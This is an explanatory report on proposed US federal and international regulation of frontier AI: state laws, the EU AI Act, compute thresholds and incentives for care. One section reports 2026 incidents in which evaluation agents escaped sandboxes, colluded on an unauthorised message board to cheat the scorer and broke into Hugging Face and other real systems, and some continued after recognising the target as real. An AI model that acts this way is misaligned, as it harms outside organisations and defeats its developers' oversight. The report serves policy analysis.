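# Proposals for US Federal Law and International Treaties to Regulate Frontier AI Development

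## What is being regulated, and what rules exist now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions, summarise a contract and operate a computer for a user. Only a few companies have the money and chips to build one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Members of Congress have proposed federal laws that would bind these companies, and researchers and campaign groups have drafted treaties that would do the same across borders. Some proposals would require developers to protect their models from theft or let outsiders inspect them. Others go further and would require a government's permission before training begins, or ban certain models altogether.

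As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is federal or international law. The current binding rules come mainly from three US states and the European Union, and the state rules mostly concern what developers must document and disclose. What the proposals would add depends on how a company builds a model and at which points an authority can intervene.

### How companies build and use a frontier model

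To train a model, a developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips and connects them into a cluster in a data centre so that they work together on one calculation. The model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which are random at first. The cluster runs text through the formula to produce a guess at the next word or piece of a word, compares the guess with what actually comes next, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. It repeats this over trillions of words.

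Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs. Weights matter to legislators because anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which can fit on a portable hard drive. A thief would also need far less hardware to run the model than the developer needed to train it.

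Legislators usually measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, commonly 10^26 operations in American law. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers bought from 2023 on, performs at most about 10^15 such operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach 10^26.

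After this first run, a model merely continues text, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The Illinois statute and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* count the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. A developer that spends 0.9 × 10^26 operations on the first run and another 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model under both laws, although neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

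Before the public sees the model, the developer's staff use it, often for months, to write code and run experiments, including experiments for the next model. If recursive self-improvement happens, with AI systems building more capable AI systems with little human involvement, it would begin during this internal use. To release a model, most American developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet, which lets them switch that access off. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the copies.

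### Where a law can act

Hardware is the earliest point at which AI development can be regulated. Computing clusters are large, expensive and hard to hide, and few companies make the chips. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the coming session by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Congress may restrict AI chip exports before the year ends. It also lists several bills on data centres, but these address energy, water and electricity costs rather than model capabilities.

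Some rules apply at the training stage. In Europe, a company must notify the authorities once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Officials can therefore learn of a model before it is finished. New York and Illinois will require large developers to have a statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

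Both state laws require large developers to publish a document describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. Developers choose their own level of protection, so the laws don't set a security standard in the sense the federal proposals use, which is a required level of protection against theft of a model, tampering with it, or its escape from the developer's control.

Internal use is the stage a law can most easily miss, because duties that apply only on release don't cover it, however capable the model is. New York and Illinois define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that runs a model only for its own engineers has not deployed it under either law. Both states therefore separately require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree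 on another schedule.

The two states require the developer to publish a report on the model by the day of release, but the developer does not need approval to release it. After release, a law can still require reports of accidents (within 72 hours in both states, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger) or, as in the EU, let an authority order a model withdrawn or recalled. Once a model's weights are on thousands of private computers, a recall can do little more than stop the developer from supplying more copies.

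### Development and use

Much of the dispute in later chapters depends on whether a law regulates the development of a model or its use. A rule on development binds the company that builds the model, regardless of what customers later do with it, while a use restriction prohibits particular applications or capabilities, no matter who built the system. Road law contains both kinds of rule, requiring manufacturers to fit brakes that meet a standard and drivers to obey the speed limit in any car.

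Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's powers over general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide them, while different rules govern those who deploy "high-risk" systems, the AI Act's term for AI in sensitive settings such as hiring. The two sets of rules also take effect at different times. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives new dates of 2 December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, 2 August 2028.

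In practice, the line between regulating development and regulating use is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, gives chatbots as an example. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public looks like a rule on use, but it is hard to classify if it also requires a company to change how it trains or tests the model before release. Internal use raises the same problem, since an engineer who has a model write the code for its successor is using one model and developing another.

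### The instruments, from mildest to strictest

The proposals draw on a few legal tools. The table lists them in rough order of strictness and shows how each would apply to a restaurant.

| Instrument | Definition | The restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A developer promises something that no law obliges it to do. | The owner hangs up a sign promising a clean kitchen. |
| Disclosure | A developer must publish or report facts about its models and how it handles their risks. | The menu must list allergens. |
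| Audit | An outside examiner must check whether the developer does what it claims or what the law demands. | An outside inspector must go through the kitchen once a year and write a report. |
| Binding standard | The law fixes a level of safety or security that every developer must meet. | The refrigerator must stay below five degrees. |
| Licence | A developer must obtain permission from an authority before it trains or releases a model. | The owner may not open until the city grants a permit. |
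| Prohibition | Nobody may build, release or use a certain kind of system. | No restaurant may serve a certain poisonous fish. |

The order is rough because a demanding standard can cost a company more than a licence that the authority grants to every applicant, and most statutes combine several tools.

Leading developers voluntarily wrote and published their own plans for managing catastrophic risk before any state required it. The New York legislature credits them with this in its findings, but complains that not all of them give consistent and sufficient information. The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures too. A White House executive order of June 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum mentions, set up a framework under which developers may choose to share models with the government for security testing before release.

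Disclosure requirements can make a company's own commitments enforceable. New York's law requires a large developer to publish a risk plan and comply with it. The developer writes the plan itself, but if it does not comply, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, treats independent verification as the significant new element in Illinois, since earlier laws relied on documents that developers produced themselves. The Illinois auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and on its internal controls. The federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum examined goes further. Its independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license, would also judge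 whether a developer's efforts are adequate to the risk.

Binding standards are rarer. The closest existing example is in the EU, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU defines this duty in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice that most of the companies concerned have signed.

None of the three state laws creates a licence for frontier models. The filing requirement in New York and Illinois can resemble one, because a large developer may not operate without filing. However, the filing covers the company's identity, offices and principal owners, and in neither state does it depend on a finding that the model is safe.

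Existing prohibitions mostly cover uses of AI. The EU forbids AI systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or score them unfairly. Help Net Security reports that a further ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of people without their consent, takes effect on 2 December 2026. Bills now before Congress would instead ban a level of capability, artificial superintelligence. The term roughly means AI that surpasses human ability across most fields, though each bill and treaty draft defines it differently.

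An emergency order is a temporary government order to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent danger. It does not fit on the ladder because it can accompany any of the other instruments. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to issue such orders.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. Crowell & Moring's survey, dated 18 November 2026, describes the measures before Congress as proposals. The law firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation in January, but it calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

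Three states have acted in the meantime. California was first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Of the three states' laws, only SB 53 has main duties that already apply. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before.

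New York's RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Its final version followed on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The latest of these laws is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Under the Act, the filing duty starts on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a risk plan and hire an auditor start a year later. Crowell & Moring regards the three laws together as essentially a national framework. Congress could still undo it through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

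The European Union has the broadest law in force, the AI Act, which dates from 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office can demand information, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

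It is not yet clear how much effect these powers will have. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers and is holding its formal powers in reserve. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to EUbusiness. Lawfare cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

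There is no binding global treaty on frontier AI, though the United Nations has produced non-binding work on the subject. A treaty would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. A state legislature can largely take this for granted because the state has its own courts and investigators.

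## The argument for binding rules instead of voluntary commitments

The case for a federal law on frontier AI rests on four claims. Frontier systems can seriously harm people who have no dealings with the company that built them. Competition leads developers to take less care than they would if they could decide together. Companies break voluntary promises under that competitive pressure. And a government can write and enforce rules that do more good than harm. The argument needs all four. If companies reliably kept their promises, for example, a law would add little except paperwork, and someone who accepts the first three claims could still oppose a law because they think regulators are incompetent.

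### Harm to outsiders

The best-documented evidence of harm to outsiders comes from the developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents, meaning each worked through a long task with software tools, without a person approving each step. The tests should have had no connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the barriers and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. There they obtained a limited amount of private data.

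The agents attacked another company without being told to, while trying to score well on a test that contained many tasks they could not solve. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In late May, OpenAI staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant. The company's monitoring did not raise the decisive alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

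OpenAI let three outsiders examine the episode: two from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack. Most often they joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR took no payment, but its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, and almost all the data came from a single week. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion went or whether the repairs will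 work, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those points.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, the earliest in April, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. In the most serious incident, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

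Anthropic regards these incidents mainly as badly configured tests. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests. The models also lacked the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, which the company says would have blocked what they did. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own agents. When it gave a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

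That explanation is a good answer to anyone who treats the incidents as a sample of how released products behave. It is a weaker answer to the claim about outsiders, because Hugging Face and the other victims suffered intrusions from tests they had no part in setting up. Preventing configuration mistakes is also a large part of what safety rules do in other industries. The explanation fits OpenAI's case poorly. Anthropic points out that its own models used an open path, while OpenAI's had to defeat a barrier. OpenAI also lists its models' misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) among the causes.

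Even in Anthropic's tests, the false belief that the target was simulated does not fully explain the models' behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. The newest of the three models stopped once it had identified the target as real. Anthropic finds that encouraging but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

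Neither disclosure shows large-scale harm. The victims lost some data and had to repair their systems, and nobody reported injuries or lasting damage. Predicting a catastrophe from these incidents therefore requires extrapolation. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. It calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last one. The extrapolation seems reasonable for cyberattacks, because a group of agents that can break into one company for exam answers could presumably break into another for something worse. The summer's incidents provide much weaker support for extrapolating to biological weapons or a lasting loss of control.

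### Why competitors take too little care

A company that harms outsiders usually has reasons to avoid doing so again, including lawsuits and embarrassed customers. Advocates of regulation therefore have to explain why those reasons are not enough, and they usually point to competition. An example with two companies, A and B, shows how this works. Each company can be careful, testing at length and delaying a model when something looks wrong, or it can be careless. The numbers represent whatever the companies value, such as profit.

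| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A is careless | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 5 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. A gets 1 more by being careless in either case, so carelessness is what game theory calls a dominant strategy. B is in the same position and reasons the same way. Both are therefore careless and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had been careful. Promising to be careful doesn't change this, because each company still gains 1 by breaking its promise.

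Now suppose a government fines careless companies, and let F be the expected fine, which is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A careless company now gets 5 − F if its rival is careful and 2 − F if its rival is careless, while a careful company still gets 4 and 1 in those cases. If F is greater than 1, a company does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

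Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the government catches careless companies 20 per cent of the time, the fine must exceed 5, the most any company can earn in the example, to bring the expected fine above 1. At 5 per cent detection, the fine must exceed 20. A government may be unable to collect that much, so at some point it does better to inspect more often than to raise the penalty. New York's penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. At 20 per cent detection, the expected fine is at most $200,000, which would deter only carelessness that saves a company less than that.

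The conclusion depends on the numbers, and there are two good reasons to question them. One is that real companies face each other repeatedly. Suppose each company is careful until it catches the other being careless, and is careless from then on. The first company to be careless gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. It gains overall only if it values each round at less than a third of the one before, so patient rivals could stay careful without government enforcement. But they would have to see each other's lapses. OpenAI needed about two months to understand what its own agents were doing, and a rival would have had far less information.

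The other doubt is whether a company that is careless while its rival is careful would really get 5. It may lose customers after an accident and end up with, say, 3. Each company would then do best by matching its rival's level of care. Such companies need assurance that the others will be careful more than they need the threat of a fine, and a joint promise with trustworthy inspection might provide that assurance.

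There is little direct evidence on which version is closer to the truth. OpenAI's account of July describes no decision to trade safety for speed. The company already had software that monitored its models' reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This looks more like disorganisation than a deliberate risk. However, OpenAI also says its new precautions have brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", which confirms that precautions take time a competitor could use.

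The companies' totals in the table also leave out losses to the public, such as those that Hugging Face and others like it bear when both companies are careless. Even if the two companies cooperated perfectly, they might therefore agree on less care than everyone else would want.

### What became of the promises

Several developers had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office dated 3 September 2026, quotes Meta as saying that it would "stop development" under such conditions and OpenAI as saying that it would "halt further development". Anthropic gave more detail in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic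 committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new policy relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

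Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic can answer that the policy always provided for regular updates, but a promise the company can rewrite gives outsiders little to rely on. Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May.

The episode is strong evidence that a developer will not bind itself alone, since Anthropic's reasoning almost exactly matched the right-hand column of the table, where A gets 1 from care and 2 from carelessness. It is weaker evidence about joint promises. That column is the same whether a careless company earns 5 or 3 against a careful rival, so Anthropic's decision does not show what it would do if its competitors were also careful.

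A joint promise followed seven months later. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. The companies committed themselves to four steps:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems.
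- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said the firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says that it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The companies choose their own auditors, and the text does not set a common testing method. The Accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by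 Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies added deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January deadline. It is therefore too early to say whether the signatories will meet their commitments.

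If companies mainly need assurance that their rivals are being careful, the external audits are the most useful part of the Accord. But under the four steps, the auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals don't see the findings and can't use them to judge whether they can be careful without falling behind. If a company gains from being careless even when its rivals are careful, the Accord works only to the extent that breaking it would lose the company customers, investors or the president's goodwill.

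Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work in 2026 though no law required it. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, when the victims it later contacted were still unaware. It then published the results itself. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model chiefly responsible for the July breach, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run. Given these measures, Sanders's office is too harsh in claiming that none of the companies has taken "meaningful steps" to back up its pledges.

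The pauses were short, though. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August. Both companies acted after their models had entered other people's systems, and each set its own safety standard for resuming. Anthropic withdrew a more demanding kind of pledge, to pause before a danger materialises.

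### Whether government would do better

Even if voluntary promises are too weak, Congress could rely on liability law instead of writing safety rules. Under liability law, a company that causes harm must compensate the victims. In the two-company example, expected damages have the same effect as an expected fine, making care the more profitable choice once they exceed 1. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its own systems best, and it costs a careful company little. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act take this approach.

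Liability works only if victims know that someone has harmed them and can show who did it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so without its disclosure they would have had no reason to sue. A lawsuit would also have raised the difficult question of how to divide blame between Anthropic and the firm that helped run the tests.

Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent very large accidents. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $500 billion accident than a $50 billion one. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap, but insurers can cover only so much. Liability therefore works well for harms that are frequent, moderate and easy to trace, but poorly for rare disasters. Liability and binding rules can also support each other, because a court can use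 a legal safety standard to decide whether a developer was negligent.

Another objection is that officials don't understand frontier models well enough to regulate them. National Law Review notes that companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that rules prescribing every safeguard could soon be outdated. The staffing problems of the EU's AI Office suggest that the concern is justified, but it applies most strongly to detailed technical rules. Many of OpenAI's failures in July concerned who had to be told and who could stop a test. The company now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspector with a modest technical background could check from the records whether they do.

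Governments can also draw on outside expertise. GovAI credits the companies' own safety policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A statute could also give outside experts a right to the access they now have to negotiate. METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like the one in July. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months, and the company under investigation currently decides how much outside investigation takes place.

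Critics also fear that regulation will entrench the largest firms, since a $5 million-a-year compliance department is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but crippling for one with $20 million. Smaller developers already feel shut out. When the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August 2026 to discuss rules for frontier models, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller labs were unhappy that the government was keeping its rules private. Legislators can exempt small companies, as New York and Illinois do from the main duties in their laws, but the problem is more serious with licences, because the licensing authority decides who may compete at all.

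The hardest part of the argument to establish is that the benefits of regulation exceed its costs. Suppose a law costs $1 billion a year and guards against an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points. Supporters regard this as a low bar. Opponents can reply that almost any rule looks worthwhile if the imagined accident is large enough. Neither side has much data, because no accident on that scale has happened and most of the duties in the state laws have yet to begin. The case is strongest for inexpensive rules that would have helped in July, such as mandatory monitoring during tests, and weaker for rules that would halt development based on a forecast.

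A national law also does not bind foreign developers. If it slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on, the United States is like the careful company that gets 1. Opponents conclude that Congress should not pass such a law, while supporters conclude that the United States should also seek a treaty.

### Where the companies stand

Some of the companies that a law would bind are asking for one. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that they coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. No company can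 carry out the other two alone. Earlier in the year, Semafor reports, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similarly suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulatory input.

The heads of Nvidia and Meta, by contrast, want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. They do not reject all oversight, however, as both companies signed the Accord, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a significant positive step". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America "must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

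Each company's position suits its own interests. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and would find it harder to overtake them if everyone had to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford compliance costs that would burden smaller rivals, and preemption could spare them from having to follow different laws in different states. Both also had reason to appear responsible after the summer's incidents.

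These interests are a reason to read each company's preferred bill closely, but they don't settle whether regulation is a good idea. In the two-company example, a developer that sincerely wants to be careful also gains from a law, because it gets 4 instead of 2. Huang himself accepts that government is needed where his company's own efforts fall short. He told the senators that "no company alone can stop" the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China and that industry and government would have to work together.

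## Which models and companies a law would cover

A law on frontier AI has to define which models or companies it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says most people in industry and government accept that the most advanced systems should form a separate legal category. They agree less on where that category begins. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of existing rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the rules impose similar duties but differ in what they govern.

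Legislators can decide which models and companies to cover based on training computation, company size or demonstrated capability. Developers can easily calculate training computation and estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Company size indicates who can afford to comply, but a small company can own a dangerous model. A capability test measures danger more directly, but it can't be run until the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

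### The definitions in the bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, uses both computation and company size to determine coverage. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) also count, a developer can't avoid the law by switching number formats. As in New York and Illinois, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, and so does any other substantial modification. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model.

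The bill then sorts frontier developers by size:

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI-related development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier. The amounts are totals for the preceding 36 months, include the company's affiliates, and are recalculated on the first day of each month. Spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. The duties to publish a risk plan and hire an auditor start at the large tier, while assessment by an IVO applies only to the very large tier.

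The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations used in training, but it sets no minimum company size. It covers any "particular model, program, or tool", so a system that only forecasts the weather would count if its training exceeded the threshold. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A start-up that downloads another company's model and substantially retrains it for sale could therefore have the same duty to submit to federal testing as the original developer.

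The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use training computation to determine which systems to pause temporarily and capability to determine which to ban permanently. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the pause in the House version, H.R. 10538, would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the secretary of a new federal department would adjust that figure every year. The permanent ban would cover, roughly, AI that at least matches people across a broad range of tasks or could disempower humanity, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

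The EU also uses 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model above that line poses "systemic risk", its term for a risk of large-scale harm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set 10^26 as the threshold for reporting to the US government.

### Working out a model's total

A developer can estimate training computation with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

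A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the thresholds in the EU and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but below those in the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938. If the developer then spends 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the FRONTIER Act covers the model. S. 2938 doesn't list which stages count, although reinforcement learning is training in the ordinary sense of the word.

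Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters in use. A model with 10^12 parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same text, compared with 1.2 × 10^26 if it used them all. Two models with weight files of the same size can therefore fall on different sides of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

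Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pre-training, the first large training run. They argued that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation, that research linking computation to performance concerned pre-training alone, and that recounting each version would be a heavy burden because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The first point doesn't hold for the model in the example, whose reinforcement learning takes 83 per cent as much computation as its pre-training. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that developers' reliance on ever larger pre-training runs was ending. If so, a count that leaves out reinforcement learning would miss a growing share of the computation used in training.

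The FRONTIER Act's method can still burden companies that adapt other people's models. If a company downloads a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, and the company appears to have made a frontier model with a fiftieth of the work. The bill's size test would excuse most companies in this position, but S. 2938 has no such test.

Developers could also exploit gaps in the counting rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that counting only complete training runs, and leaving out discarded branches, would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions the "original training run" but doesn't specify how to treat abandoned attempts.

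### Capability that the count misses

Developers can build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model compute for unusually long when someone uses it. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", is the clearest problem. It can give a developer comparable capabilities with much less computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

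Suppose the model from the earlier example generates 5 × 10^12 tokens of text, and its developer trains a student model with 2 × 10^10 parameters on this text. This training takes 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

Other counting rules give different totals. A recital (explanatory passage) of the EU AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher used 5 × 10^24 operations to write the text. Including them raises the student's total to 5.6 × 10^24, still below 10^25. If a law also counted the teacher's training, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26, above every threshold in the bills. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supports counting teacher models. The FRONTIER Act includes modifications of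 "a preceding foundation model", but a student that starts from random parameters is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher.

The developer in this example would still have duties under the FRONTIER Act if it were large enough, because it trained the teacher. But its risk plan has to cover only its frontier models, so the plan could leave out the student. A competitor that paid for the teacher's answers and trained a similar student on them might have no duties under the Act.

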